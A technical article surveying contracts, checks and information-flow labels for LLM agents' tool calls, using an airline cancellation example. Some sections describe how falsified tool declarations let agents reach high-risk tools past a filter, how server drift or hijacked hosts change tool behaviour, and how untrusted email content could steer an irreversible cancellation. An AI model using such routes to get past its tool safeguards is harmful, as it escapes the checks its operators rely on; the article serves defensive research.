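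Time limits have become more important because the Model Context Protocol (MCP) no longer keeps sessions. A server that needs to remember a shopping basket returns a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls, according to MCP's release post. The specification suggests stating the basket's lifetime in the tool's description. A model can read there that baskets expire after 24 hours, but a harness can't check whether a basket has expired unless something first converts that text into data.

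Some of this may change, since the Model Context Protocol project lists draft proposals for preflight checks, labels for trust and sensitivity, and a fuller set of annotations. For now, a designer who wants preconditions and effects has to keep them outside the protocol.

### ToolGate

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds preconditions and postconditions to the model's choice of tool. The harness keeps a typed state $S$, a set of entries $(k, v, \sigma)$, each with a key, a value and the value's type. The state starts with facts from the user's request, such as `reservation_id: RES123`. Every tool $t$ has a contract, written $\{P_t\}\ t\ \{Q_t\}$ in Hoare's notation. The precondition $P_t$ is a function that takes $S$ and returns true or false. The postcondition $Q_t$ does the same with $S$ and the tool's result $r_t$.

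When the model wants a tool, it describes what it needs. A search finds the ten tools with the closest descriptions, and a small ranking model gives each candidate a probability $p_{\text{rank}}(t)$. ToolGate then removes every tool whose precondition fails in $S$ and rescales the rest so that their probabilities again sum to one:

$$p^*(t) = \frac{p_{\text{rank}}(t)\cdot \mathbf{1}[S \models P_t]}{\sum_{t'} p_{\text{rank}}(t')\cdot \mathbf{1}[S \models P_{t'}]}$$

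The factor $\mathbf{1}[S \models P_t]$ is 1 if the precondition holds in $S$ and 0 if it fails. Suppose the ranking model gives `Cancel-Resv` 0.5, `Get-Resv` 0.3 and `No-Flown` 0.2, and $S$ contains only the reservation's ID. The precondition for `Cancel-Resv` fails, so `Get-Resv` rises to $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$ and `No-Flown` to $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. ToolGate cannot choose `Cancel-Resv` until $S$ contains the facts it requires, however highly the model ranks it.

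After the call, ToolGate checks whether the result is well formed and satisfies $Q_t$. If it does, ToolGate writes the result into $S$ and shows it to the model. Otherwise it discards the result, leaves $S$ unchanged and tries another candidate.

$S$ therefore contains only the starting facts and results that passed their postconditions. Liu and colleagues also sketch a proof that whole runs are safe, assuming every contract is sound. But both guarantees concern what is recorded in $S$, and discarding a result does not undo what the tool did. In one example, a weather tool correctly returns 72 degrees and sunny for New York, but the contract also requires humidity, so ToolGate discards the result and calls another weather service. This adds one call, but if `Refund-Resv` paid the customer and left a field out of its reply, the same procedure could lead to a second payment.

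### What ToolGate's tests show

Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate with four models on two benchmarks. ToolBench has over 16,000 web services and three groups of tasks, G1 to G3. Its pass rate is the share of tasks solved, and its win rate is how often an LLM judge prefers the solution to that of a plain ReAct agent. MCP-Universe uses live MCP servers. The strongest of the five baselines was ToolChain*, which searches over sequences of tool calls. Each cell gives ToolGate's score and then ToolChain*'s, in per cent:

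| Model | Location navigation (45 tasks) | Repository management (33 tasks) | Financial analysis (40 tasks) | ToolBench G3, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-235B | 18.9 / 16.7 | 21.2 / 18.2 | 60.0 / 55.0 | 82.3 / 83.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.2 / 18.9 | 24.2 / 21.2 | 67.5 / 62.5 | 81.3 / 88.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5 / 30.0 | 45.5 / 39.4 | 90.0 / 85.0 | 95.3 / 92.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3 / 27.8 | 42.4 / 36.4 | 87.5 / 80.0 | 93.5 / 90.0 |

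ToolGate also had the highest pass rate in every ToolBench group, by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Each MCP-Universe gap amounts to only one to three tasks, so the gaps are smaller than they look, but all twelve favour ToolGate. ToolGate lost on the G3 win rate with Qwen and, more clearly, with DeepSeek, where it solved more tasks than ToolChain* but the judge preferred its solutions less often.

Averaged over the three MCP-Universe domains, ToolGate led ToolChain* by 3.8 points with DeepSeek and 5.5 with GPT-5.2. Removing the preconditions cost slightly less than that lead, while removing the postconditions cost about twice as much. These are the average success rates:

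| Version | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolGate | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| without preconditions | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| without postconditions | 30.9% | 46.2% |
| without either | 27.2% | 37.6% |
| ReAct | 25.6% | 36.0% |

Without contracts, ToolGate is barely better than ReAct, so nearly all of its advantage comes from the contract checks. Postconditions matter more than preconditions. In the DeepSeek comparison that ToolGate lost by 7.5 points, dropping the preconditions raised its win rate from 81.3% to 82.8%.

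ToolGate's contracts rejected 29.4% of all attempted calls on MCP-Universe. The largest groups were invented values such as file IDs that don't exist (8.4%), empty results (6.3%) and badly formatted calls (5.1%). Only 4.1% were calls that skipped a necessary earlier step, such as cancelling a booking before checking the flights. A good schema could catch the formatting errors and many of the empty results. So ToolGate is good evidence that checking calls and replies helps, but weaker evidence that conditions on the state of the world help.

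The contracts were probably simple. Liu and colleagues worked from the tools' official documentation, but they don't say who or what turned it into conditions, or how often the conditions were wrong. In their example of a video search, the precondition is that $S$ contains a query, which it does from the start. The postcondition requires a list in which every video has a title and an address, so an empty list passes. The published algorithm tests preconditions before the model fills in the arguments. Since the system reportedly blocks invented IDs, the real implementation must also check the arguments somewhere. This check is essential for cancellations because a customer may have one booking that qualifies and another that doesn't.

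### Why a check on the result helps so much

A formula from robotics suggests why postconditions did more than preconditions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, consider a step that succeeds with probability $p$ and an evaluator that judges each attempt correctly with probability $\alpha$. If the agent retries whenever the evaluator reports failure, up to $k$ attempts in all, the step truly succeeds with probability

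$$p^* = p\,\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r}, \qquad r = p(1-\alpha) + (1-p)\alpha,$$

where $r$ is the chance that an attempt leads to a retry. With $p = 0.85$ and no evaluator, a 20-step task succeeds about 4% of the time. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time, with five attempts allowed, raises each step to 98% and the whole task to about 67%. One that is right half the time lowers each step to 82%, which is worse than having no evaluator.

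The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that repeating them is harmless. At 90% accuracy, 8.5% of first attempts would succeed and still lead to a retry. This wastes only a little time when a robot picks up a cup again, but an airline loses money if it refunds a ticket twice. A contract for a tool that changes state should therefore say whether the agent may repeat a call. After an unclear reply, the harness should read the reservation again before it tries another refund.

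### Values that expire or must stay intact

Some conditions limit how an agent may later use a value that a tool returns. For example, a cloud storage service may issue a download link that works for 30 seconds and contains a digital signature, so changing one character breaks it. An input schema can require a text field for the link, but it cannot require that the field contain the exact text an earlier call returned, or that the agent use the link before a deadline.

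Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ContractBench*, call such a condition an observation contract and write it as $C = (o, t_{\text{issue}}, \tau, \pi)$. Here $o$ is the value, $t_{\text{issue}}$ the time of issue, $\tau$ its lifetime and $\pi$ a test that the value is intact. If the agent submits $o'$ at time $t'$, it satisfies the contract when

$$t_{\text{issue}} \le t' < t_{\text{issue}} + \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \pi(o') = 1.$$

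The test compares SHA-256 hashes, which in practice match only if the two texts are identical. The two conditions are independent. Requesting a new link fixes an expired one, but the agent can damage the new link in the same way.

ContractBench has 33 tasks built on such values, with a simulated clock and automatic scoring from the request log. In one task, the agent gets three links that last 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that leaves the 10-second link until last reaches it at 16 seconds, after it has expired. In another task, a signed link has a 256-character query string but the tool accepts only 200 characters of input, so the agent has to store the link and pass a short reference to it.

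Wang, He and colleagues ran 38 models three times on each task. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding in 77.8% of runs, and GPT-5.2 came second with 74.8%. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 scored 70.7%, but its successor GPT-5.1 scored only 48.5%, and most of the added failures were in keeping values intact. The tests were run in the spring of 2026, and today's models may score higher. The scores also do not measure how often agents fail in ordinary work, because the tasks were designed to be hard, and 24 of the 33 combine time pressure with exact copying.

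A better model would not remove every cause of failure, because software between the model and the server can cut off long inputs, re-encode characters or reorder a link's parameters, and the change never appears in the model's input. Feedback after a failure helped little, and it can't restore a link that has expired. When the researchers reran 42 failed GPT-5.1 episodes, 6 succeeded with no hint, 5 with a misleading hint and 8 with the correct one.

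They recommend moving the work from the model to the harness, which would keep the original value and give the model a short handle. When the model uses the handle in a call, the harness would substitute the value. Tools would also return expiry times as data, so the harness could refuse a stale value or fetch a new one. MCP's handles are a partial step in this direction. They are short, but the model still has to copy them correctly.

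### Tools that can do almost anything

All these levels assume that a tool has a definite job. But many agents rely on a command shell, a web browser or a code interpreter, which can do almost anything their user account permits. An example tool in MCP's documentation, `execute_sql`, takes a region and a database query, both as text. Its schema is complete, but a query that counts bookings and a query that deletes them all both satisfy it. In a browser, `click(x, y)` can close an advertisement or cancel a flight, depending on the page.

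An accurate contract for a shell is close to $\{\text{true}\}\ \text{run}(c)\ \{\text{true}\}$. Any command may run, and the contract guarantees nothing about the result. This triple is valid for every command $c$, so a checker can't use it to reject anything. Planning is also harder. If the contract lists no effects, a planner will never choose the shell, and if it lists every possible effect, the shell will appear to satisfy every requirement. The shell returns an exit code, but that shows only whether the command reported an error.

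A checker can sometimes work out a command's effects from the command itself. This is feasible for many database queries, because a program can parse a query and identify which tables it changes. No checker can do this for all code, by a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Blocking particular commands gives little protection, since an agent that can't use the delete command can write a short script that removes the same file.

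The usual reply is to wrap the general tool in narrow ones. The airline would take `execute_sql` away from the agent and offer a cancellation tool that runs one fixed statement:

```
UPDATE reservations SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = :id AND status = 'active' AND flown_flights = 0
  AND booked_at >= now() - interval '24 hours'
```

The agent supplies only the ID. If any condition is false, the statement changes nothing. The database tests the conditions as it makes the change, so the agent cannot act on outdated information about flown flights. The database therefore enforces the preconditions whether or not the harness checks them.

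Wrapping also helps when the underlying system gives no clear result. Thea, a robot harness by Wang, Wang and colleagues, offers navigation and manipulation as separate tools, although the software behind them produces a continuous stream of movements and doesn't signal when it has finished. Each tool has a postcondition that the model never sees. A separate evaluator uses it to judge every manipulation, so the model does not judge its own work.

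Narrow tools make an agent less flexible. If a customer's name is misspelt and the airline has written no tool for correcting names, the agent must pass the case to a person, whereas with `execute_sql` it could have fixed the record in one call. Programmers also have to write and maintain every wrapper, and the model has to choose from a longer list of tools. Narrow tools can still be combined in unintended ways, as when a customer upgrades to business class in order to cancel. For an airline, whose tasks are few and repetitive, narrow tools are probably worth these drawbacks. But a coding agent is useful largely because it can run commands that nobody foresaw, so restricting it to a fixed set of tools would make it much less useful.

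Designers can also keep the general tool and restrict what it can access or change. A shell might run in a container (an isolated environment) with one writable folder and no network access, or a database account might have read-only permission. The contract can then include a frame clause, such as "nothing outside this folder changes", that holds for every command as long as the isolation works. The isolation limits the damage, but the contract still doesn't specify which command a planner should use to get the result the task requires.

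## Where tool contracts come from and whether tools keep them

Every check on a plan assumes that the contracts are true. If the contract for `Cancel-Resv` states that cancelling puts the seats back on sale, a checker will accept a plan that gives those seats to another passenger, even if the tool never releases them. A contract can be false from the start because its author made a mistake or lied, or become false later when somebody changes the tool.

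### Three sources of contracts

A person can write a contract by hand, a language model can draft it from the tool's documentation, or software can infer it from records of earlier runs.

Someone who knows the airline can write down rules that appear in neither the tool's code nor its documentation, but this is slow. The specifications for Soteria took hours to write. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) relied on twelve handwritten contracts for seven services, whereas *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry, where anyone can publish a server.

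A language model can draft contracts much faster, but the contracts will have the same gaps as the documentation. If the documentation for a cancellation tool doesn't mention seats, the model has to guess what happens to them after a cancellation.

A contract can be inferred from records of what the tool did in past runs. Daikon, an older program that does this, looks for formulas of certain fixed kinds that held in every recorded run. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) points out that this method is neither sound nor complete. The records cover only some of the possible inputs, and a bug in the tool can end up in the contract.

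Runs also can't show what the tool's owner permits. The cancellation tool in *GRADUS* accepts a half-flown trip, so a record of such a cancellation would suggest that a trip can be cancelled after part of it has been flown. The tool does allow this, but the airline forbids it. Such rules have to come from a person or a policy document.

### Learning contracts with Contract2Tool

In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) compared documentation with recorded runs. They write a contract as $c = (R, E, \rho, k)$, where $R$ is the set of facts the agent must have before the call, $E$ the set of facts it gains, $\rho$ a risk label (low, medium or high) and $k$ an optional cost. The facts come from a fixed list. A contract can require an event's ID for changing a calendar event, but it cannot compare values, so the airline's 24-hour rule would need its own fact, such as "the booking is recent", which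 an earlier tool would have to establish. The contract also cannot list facts that a call makes false.

The test used 100 synthetic tools with known correct contracts. Babu and Iyer gave several language models increasing amounts of evidence about each tool, starting with its name. The models wrote contracts in a fixed format, and ordinary code then matched synonyms to the list of facts and rejected anything invalid.

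Each recorded run contains a tool call, its output, and the states before and after the call. The facts that are new in the second state are the tool's effects. Preconditions are harder to infer from a successful run, because a fact may have been present without being necessary. Failed runs would help, but the experiments used mostly successful ones, so the preconditions had to come from the schema and documentation. The model chose the risk label from the same evidence.

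The precondition and effect scores below are F1 scores, which equal 1 when a contract lists all the right facts and no wrong ones. The first four rows are averages over several models, and the last row is for one strong model.

| Evidence | Preconditions | Effects | Risk label correct | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% | 43% |
| Name and description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% | 44% |
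| The same and schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% | 54% |
| The same and documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% | 51% |
| Documentation and runs, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 | | 77% |

With schemas, the models inferred the preconditions almost perfectly, but their inferences about effects got slightly worse as they were given more information. In one case, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events. This is a fair description for a human reader, but it omits the event ID, which the next tool needs and which the search supplied in the recorded runs.

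Such a small error matters because Babu and Iyer use the contracts to decide which tool the agent sees. A filter finds the most efficient chain of tools from the facts the agent has to the goal, and shows the agent only the next tool in that chain. If a contract leaves out an effect, the chain can break and the filter can hide a tool the agent needs. Over 283 steps for which the right tool was known, the filter showed it 84.1% of the time with the contracts Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, and every time with those it wrote from runs.

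Four models then attempted 102 calendar, email and file tasks under different filters. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.

| What decides which tools the agent sees | Tasks completed | Tools shown per step | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it sees all of them | 77.5% | 100 | 26,172 |
| Keyword matching | 62.0% | 5 | 4,482 |
| Current state | 62.0% | 5.7 | 4,648 |
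| Handmade contracts | 99.0% | 1 | 2,532 |
| Learned contracts | 98.0% | 1 | 2,528 |

Learned contracts cut token use by 90% and did almost as well as handmade ones. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with the learned contracts, and the other three models scored the same with both. But the agent saw only one tool at each step, so the results mostly measure whether the filter chose well. The recorded runs were also correct solutions to benchmark tasks, apparently the same tasks that the agents then attempted, so they contained the links that the test required, while logs from a real company would have gaps. Babu and Iyer also simulated the tools' replies. They recommend that people review learned contracts for high-risk tools.

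### How well models write postconditions

Contract2Tool's models only had to pick facts from a list. A postcondition for `Refund-Resv` has to relate the refund to the amount on the booking's record, which is closer to programming. Prasetya and colleagues tested 24 language models on this harder task. They rewrote 40 programming exercises so that the models could not rely on memorized answers. For each exercise, a model received a description of a program and a few example inputs and outputs, but no code. It had to write a Python function that returns true only if an output is correct for its input. For 19 exercises, it also had to write a precondition.

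Each model tried every task ten times. An attempt was correct if it agreed with a reference solution on every test. Claude 3.7 did best, with 78% of its attempts correct. The best open models, Gemma 3 and Athene, reached 47%. The models generally did better on preconditions, which were mostly simpler. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

The kinds of fault are more likely to last. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, one postcondition was too strong because it required the answer to be zero or more, so it rejected the correct answer −2 for the list −5, −2, −10. Another was too weak because it required the answer to be at least as large as every number in the list but didn't require it to be in the list, so it accepted 20 for the list 5, 2, 10. Other postconditions crashed or returned a number instead of true or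 false, a fault most common among the open models.

Models also misread some tasks. One task asked for the string with the longest run of a repeated letter, and no model solved it in ten attempts. The best attempts passed 93% of the tests but also counted repeated digits.

A postcondition that is too strong raises false alarms, which people tend to notice. One that is too weak raises none. Suppose that a model writes "the refund is zero or more" for the airline's refund tool, when the full condition is "the refund equals the amount paid":

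| Refund tool | Paid | Refunded | "Zero or more" | "Equals the amount paid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | $300 | $300 | true | true |
| working | $120 | $120 | true | true |
| faulty | $300 | $0 | true | false |
| faulty | $300 | $600 | true | false |

The weak condition is true of every correct refund, so it passes any number of tests on a working tool. It also accepts both faulty refunds. In general, if the full condition $Q$ implies the weaker condition $Q'$, every correct output satisfies both, so only a wrong output can show the difference between them.

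Prasetya and colleagues therefore planted small errors in the programs to produce wrong outputs, and used a test generator to vary the inputs. Although their handwritten tests already ran every branch of every program, 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 postconditions that passed those tests failed the generated ones. The airline could test a contract the same way, by giving the checker a made-up reply with a $0 refund and seeing whether the checker rejects it.

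### When a declaration is false

A tool's publisher may also supply its contract, and may be careless or dishonest. False declarations can defeat any checker that trusts them. Iyer and Babu's filter shows the agent a high-risk tool only if the task needs it and the necessary authorisation is in place. In *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026), they measured which parts of a contract matter most for filters of this kind.

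In 25% of the trials where only the risk label was false, the agent called a tool that the filter should have hidden. When the preconditions and effects were both false, it did so in every trial. The filter uses preconditions and effects to decide whether the task needs a tool, and the risk label matters only for tools that pass this step. Raising the filter's risk aversion did not help at any of the eight settings tested.

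Iyer and Babu conclude that safety depends more on the accuracy of declared effects than on the risk label. Their data support a slightly different claim, that safety depends on declared effects and preconditions together, because falsifying either one alone changed nothing. The result also depends on this filter's design. A wrong risk label would matter much more in a harness that uses the label to decide when to ask the customer for confirmation.

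Their defence, ContractGuard, has three layers:

| Layer | What it checks | What it does if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signed origin | a trusted party signed the contract | uses a trusted copy, or removes the tool if there is none |
| Attestation | the preconditions, effects, risk label and required authorisation match the trusted copy | restores the trusted values |
| Run-time check | the tool's result contains only declared effects | keeps undeclared effects out of the agent's record of the state |

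Iyer and Babu searched a space of 2,048 combinations of false declarations and other settings. Some combinations got past the first layer or the first two, but none got past all three. A smaller test with six commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. When contracts were accurate, ContractGuard removed no tools and left task completion unchanged. These tests all ran in a simulation with 100 tools, so they don't show how much the checks would hinder a working system.

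The first two layers depend on the trusted copy. They can detect an altered contract, but if the airline signed a contract that was wrong about the seats, neither layer would catch the mistake. The run-time layer checks what the tool did but, like ToolGate's postconditions, can't undo it.

### Proving that code stays within its declaration

If a tool's code is available, a program can examine it before anyone runs the tool. Much of this work concerns skills, which are packages of written instructions for an agent, often with scripts the agent can run. A skill's manifest lists its capabilities, which here means the kinds of effect it may have on a computer system, such as reading a certain folder or contacting a certain website.

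*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines four levels of trust in a skill's manifest. A skill starts as "unverified". It becomes "declared" when a trusted signer has examined it and vouches for the manifest, "tested" when it has also passed a set of adversarial tests, and "formal" when there is a proof that a machine can check. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes a way to produce that proof.

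Let $D$ be the set of declared capabilities and $E(p)$ the set of effects that script $p$ could ever have. Computing $E(p)$ exactly is impossible in general, so an analyser computes a set $\hat{E}(p)$ that is certain to include it, and then checks that

$$E(p) \subseteq \hat{E}(p) \subseteq D.$$

If the script builds new code as it runs, the analyser has to assume that code could do anything, and the proof fails. The language model that calls the scripts can't be analysed this way, so Metere puts a dispatcher in front of the tools to reject any call whose capability is outside $D$. A third method searches all sequences of calls up to a certain length for one that changes something without a matching approved entry in the log.

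In Metere's example, a skill downloads web pages and summarises them. Its manifest declares that it contacts one website and reads one folder. The analyser finds that the script also writes to the folder, because it stores each page there before reading it. The operator can then add the missing capability or change the script. The proof is included with the skill, and the harness repeats the checks at startup, so it doesn't have to trust whoever produced the proof.

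The published software gives weaker guarantees than the theory. The proofs assume an analyser that never misses an effect, but the default analyser searches the code for known patterns, so a script that writes a file in an unlisted way could get past it. The example for the third method uses a solver to cover sequences of 100 calls, but the default version tries sequences one by one. With three declared capabilities and one symbol for everything else, there are $4^{100} \approx 10^{60}$ sequences of that length, so the default version could cover only much shorter ones.

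Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only that the code does nothing outside the list. A script that does nothing would pass, because the empty set is a subset of every $D$. The proof therefore supports a frame clause such as "no other reservation changes" but not an effect such as "the seats go back on sale". It also requires the source code, which an airline seldom has for a service that another company runs.

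### When the tool changes and the contract does not

A contract that was true when somebody signed it can become false with the tool's next release, a problem called drift. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's MCP server. If an agent asks it to create a code repository and gives only a name, version 1.4 creates a private repository and version 1.3 creates a public one. The call is valid in both versions. If the operator rolls back from version 1.4 to 1.3 after the model writes the call but before it runs, private code could become public. The agent can avoid this by explicitly asking for a private repository.

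In that case the tool's description changed too, so a program could have detected the difference. DBHub, a server for databases, kept the same relevant description in versions 0.22.2 and 0.22.6, but in read-only mode the earlier version let a certain call change data and the later one refused the same call.

Kraishan found that of the 8,900 servers in the MCP registry with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had made at least one change that left their identifiers the same. The second figure probably overstates the danger, because it includes every rewritten description, and many of those may only be clearer wording. The 370 servers that kept their name but moved to a different host are more worrying. Most of these moves were surely routine, but a takeover would look the same in the registry. The registry also keeps no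 versions of the tool definitions, so it doesn't show changes in what the tools do.

#### Ways to detect drift

The easiest method is to store a fingerprint of the tool's description with the contract. Gupta's system does this with a SHA-256 hash and also checks each call against the contract's version, permissions and declared side effects. In a test, it flagged all 35 faulty calls and blocked none of the 10 safe ones, while schema checks alone caught 8 of the faulty calls. But Gupta built the faulty calls to break rules that the system checks, so this result shows little more than that the code works. None of the faulty calls tested the fingerprint, which the system compares only when it starts. The fingerprint would also still match if the service began to write data while its description still said it was read-only.

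A harness can catch changes in a tool's behaviour by repeating old calls and comparing the replies. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a tool's replies to a set of test calls when the tool is first approved, and later sends some of the same calls again. The researchers followed 59 real tools for eleven weeks, and seven began to reply differently although they had fixed the version of every server. Some of these changes may have come from online services that the servers rely on, which can change even when a server's version is fixed.

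In an experiment with agents, this method reduced the number of tasks affected by a changed tool from 15 of 16 to 9. It can't detect a side effect that never appears in a reply, or a change that none of the test calls reaches. It is also awkward for tools that change data, since repeating a call to `Cancel-Resv` would cancel another real booking unless the airline kept some bookings for testing.

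*MCPShield* (2026) checks for some of the side effects by monitoring the server while it runs. A language model compares the server's recent and earlier behaviour, including signals such as new network connections and file writes, and scores the drift from 1 to 5. The model gives high scores only to changes that contradict the tool's description or look risky, so the result depends on its judgment.

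Kim and Kang compare the source code of different versions of a tool. When the model writes a call, their system records which version the model was given. Another version may carry out the call only if an analysis of its code shows that this call would stay within the approved effects. They tested six waiting calls, three of which would have created a public repository under the new version. The system completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. Requiring the original version blocked all six, while approving the new version as a whole let all six through. The analysis needs a handwritten profile of each tool, but 29 of the 32 releases they examined needed no changes to the profile, and the other three went to a person for review.

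#### Who keeps the contract up to date

No party can do this alone. The publisher is the first to know that a tool has changed, but may not know who relies on the old behaviour. Kraishan wants the registry to keep versions of tool definitions, publish machine-readable differences between them, and ask users for consent again when a server moves to another host. Until then, the harness can record the host and the fingerprint of each package when it first accepts them, and warn the user if either changes.

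The organisation that runs the agent should decide whether a change matters. A new default for repositories is harmless to a company that publishes all its code but serious for one that doesn't. Each contract therefore needs a version, a date and a named owner in that organisation. Some publishers already name an owner on their side. NVIDIA, for example, signs the files of the skills it verifies and adds a card listing each skill's owner, dependencies and known limitations, so a user who finds a discrepancy knows whom to ask.

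Babu and Iyer suggest that software could refresh contracts from new documentation and new runs, which would save the owner much of the work. But if a tool has started to misbehave, a contract learned from its recent runs will specify the faulty behaviour as correct, and every check will pass again. So the old contract has to stay in force until its owner has compared it with the new one and approved the changes.

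## Writing the plan as a small program and tracing its data

A contract describes a single tool, so checking a whole plan also requires tracing which values each step uses and where they came from. If the model writes its plan in a full programming language, no checker can do this in every case, for the same reason that no checker can predict what every shell command will do. Some designers therefore have the model write in a much smaller language, which limits what each step can do and lets a checker determine more without running the plan.

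### Six kinds of step

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe an agent that writes its plans in such a language. A plan is a list of steps, and there are six kinds:

| Step | What it does |
|---|---|
| `retrieve` | loads a result that the agent saved during an earlier request |
| `tool` | calls a tool, and is the only step that can change anything outside the agent |
| `q-llm` | gives data and an instruction to an isolated model, which has no tools and must reply in a set format |
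| `display` | shows text or values to the user |
| `condition` | tests something and runs one of two lists of steps |
| `loop` | runs a list of steps once for each item in a collection |

A tool's argument can be a fixed value, a variable, one field of a variable, or a list or record made from these. It can't contain arithmetic, a text template or a function call. A condition makes a single comparison, such as "equal to" or "less than", or checks that a value exists. Conditions can't be joined with "and" or "or", so the planner has to nest them. Each variable gets a value only once on any path through the plan, and a variable created inside a branch or loop disappears when the branch or loop ends.

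With these limits, a program can list everything a step depends on just by reading the plan. The plan is also certain to finish if every tool and model call finishes, because a loop can only go through the items in a collection. The drawback is that even small jobs need a tool or model call. To deduct a $50 fee from a refund, the plan has to call a calculator or use the isolated model to subtract.

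SPA calls the planner model once per request, before any tool runs. The planner receives the request, the list of tools and descriptions of saved results, but it never sees what a tool returns. If the plan is malformed or fails a check, SPA reports a failure and doesn't ask for another plan. (SPA also has a mode that hides the installed tools from the planner. The results below come from the ordinary mode, in which the planner sees them.)

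Suppose a customer writes "cancel the flight in the email from Blue Travel", and the agent has a tool that finds emails. To keep the plan short, it checks only whether any flight has flown and ignores the 24-hour rule:

```
{"steps": [
  {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "Find-Email",
   "inputs": {"sender": "Blue Travel"}, "output": "mail"},

  {"type": "q-llm", "inputs": {"var": "mail"},
   "prompt": "Return the reservation ID in this email.",
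   "output_schema": {"type": "object",
     "properties": {"id": {"type": "string"}},
     "required": ["id"], "additionalProperties": false},
   "output": "booking"},

  {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "No-Flown",
   "inputs": {"reservation_id":
     {"attr": {"var": "booking", "path": ["id"]}}},
   "output": "unflown"},

  {"type": "condition",
   "predicate": {"op": "eq", "left": {"var": "unflown"}, "right": true},
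   "true_branch": [
     {"type": "tool", "tool_name": "Cancel-Resv",
      "inputs": {"reservation_id":
          {"attr": {"var": "booking", "path": ["id"]}},
        "reason": "change of plans"},
      "output": "receipt"}],
   "false_branch": []}
]}
```

The plan has five steps, counting the cancellation inside the condition. The real format also requires two notes on every tool step and isolated model call, one giving its purpose and one describing its result. SPA stores these notes with each saved result so a later planner can tell what the result is without seeing it.

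A program can confirm that `booking` exists before step 3 uses it. It can also confirm that the cancellation happens only if no flight has flown, a condition that the plain list of calls for RES123 could not express. But the plan's false branch is empty, so a customer who has flown part of the trip would never learn why the airline refused to cancel it. A checker would also need the list of task requirements to find this fault.

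### Labels for secrecy and trust

The plan takes the reservation ID from an email, which anybody could have sent. Information-flow control is a way to decide whether that matters. It labels data, works out the labels of everything derived from that data, and forbids certain flows.

In SPA, each label has two parts. The confidentiality part $C$ records how secret a value is, and the integrity part $I$ records how far the agent can trust it. An organisation can define many levels, but two of each are enough here: public or private, and trusted or untrusted. If a value depends on two others, $x$ and $y$, it is as secret as the more secret one and as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one. With $\lambda$ for a label, private ranked above public and trusted above untrusted, the rule is

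$$\lambda(x) \sqcup \lambda(y) = \big(\max\{C(x), C(y)\},\ \min\{I(x), I(y)\}\big).$$

The organisation that runs the agent also gives every tool $f$ a policy. $C_{\text{in}}(f)$ is the highest secrecy level of data the tool may receive, and $I_{\text{in}}(f)$ is the lowest trust level its input may have. A third setting, $\lambda_{\text{out}}(f)$, is a default label for the tool's results. The results need this label because a harmless query can return private data or text that a stranger wrote.

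For each step, the checker combines the labels of all the variables in the arguments with the label of the branch that contains the step. Outside any branch, it uses the label of the user's request. The result is the effective label $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$, and the checker admits the call only if

$$C(\lambda_{\text{eff}}) \sqsubseteq C_{\text{in}}(f) \quad\text{and}\quad I_{\text{in}}(f) \sqsubseteq I(\lambda_{\text{eff}}).$$

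In words, the data must be no more secret than the tool is allowed to receive and at least as trustworthy as the tool requires. The tool's result then gets the label $\lambda_{\text{eff}} \sqcup \lambda_{\text{out}}(f)$. The isolated model's output keeps the label $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted.

Suppose that the customer's request is public and trusted, that emails are private and untrusted by default, and that all three tools may receive private data. `Find-Email` and `No-Flown` accept untrusted arguments because they only look things up, while `Cancel-Resv` requires trusted ones. The labels then develop like this:

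| Step | Effective label | Decision | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `Find-Email` | public, trusted | admit | private, untrusted |
| 2. isolated model call | private, untrusted | always allowed | private, untrusted |
| 3. `No-Flown` | private, untrusted | admit | private, untrusted |
| 4. condition | private, untrusted | always allowed | the branch becomes private, untrusted |
| 5. `Cancel-Resv` | private, untrusted | reject | |

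SPA rejects the whole plan because of step 5, before it has looked for the email. If the customer had typed "RES123" in the request, the ID would have been a fixed value with the request's label. With a trusted default label on `No-Flown`, the branch would also have been trusted, and the plan would have passed.

A branch has to inherit the label of its condition because a condition can pass on information without passing on any data. Suppose the customer writes "cancel RES123 if the organiser's email says the conference is off". Every argument of `Cancel-Resv` comes from the customer, but whether the irreversible cancellation happens still depends on an untrusted email. A condition can also break secrecy. If an agent writes to a hotel only when a passenger's private record mentions a wheelchair, the hotel learns about the wheelchair from the message's arrival, whatever its text. SPA analyses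 both branches under the condition's label because either one could run.

### CaMeL and permissions on values

CaMeL, an earlier system by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), tracks data in more detail than SPA's coarse labels do. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model turns the user's request into a plan in restricted Python, and another, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted content. An interpreter runs the plan and tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, in the computer-security sense of permissions. When the plan reaches a tool call, a policy written for that tool checks the tags.

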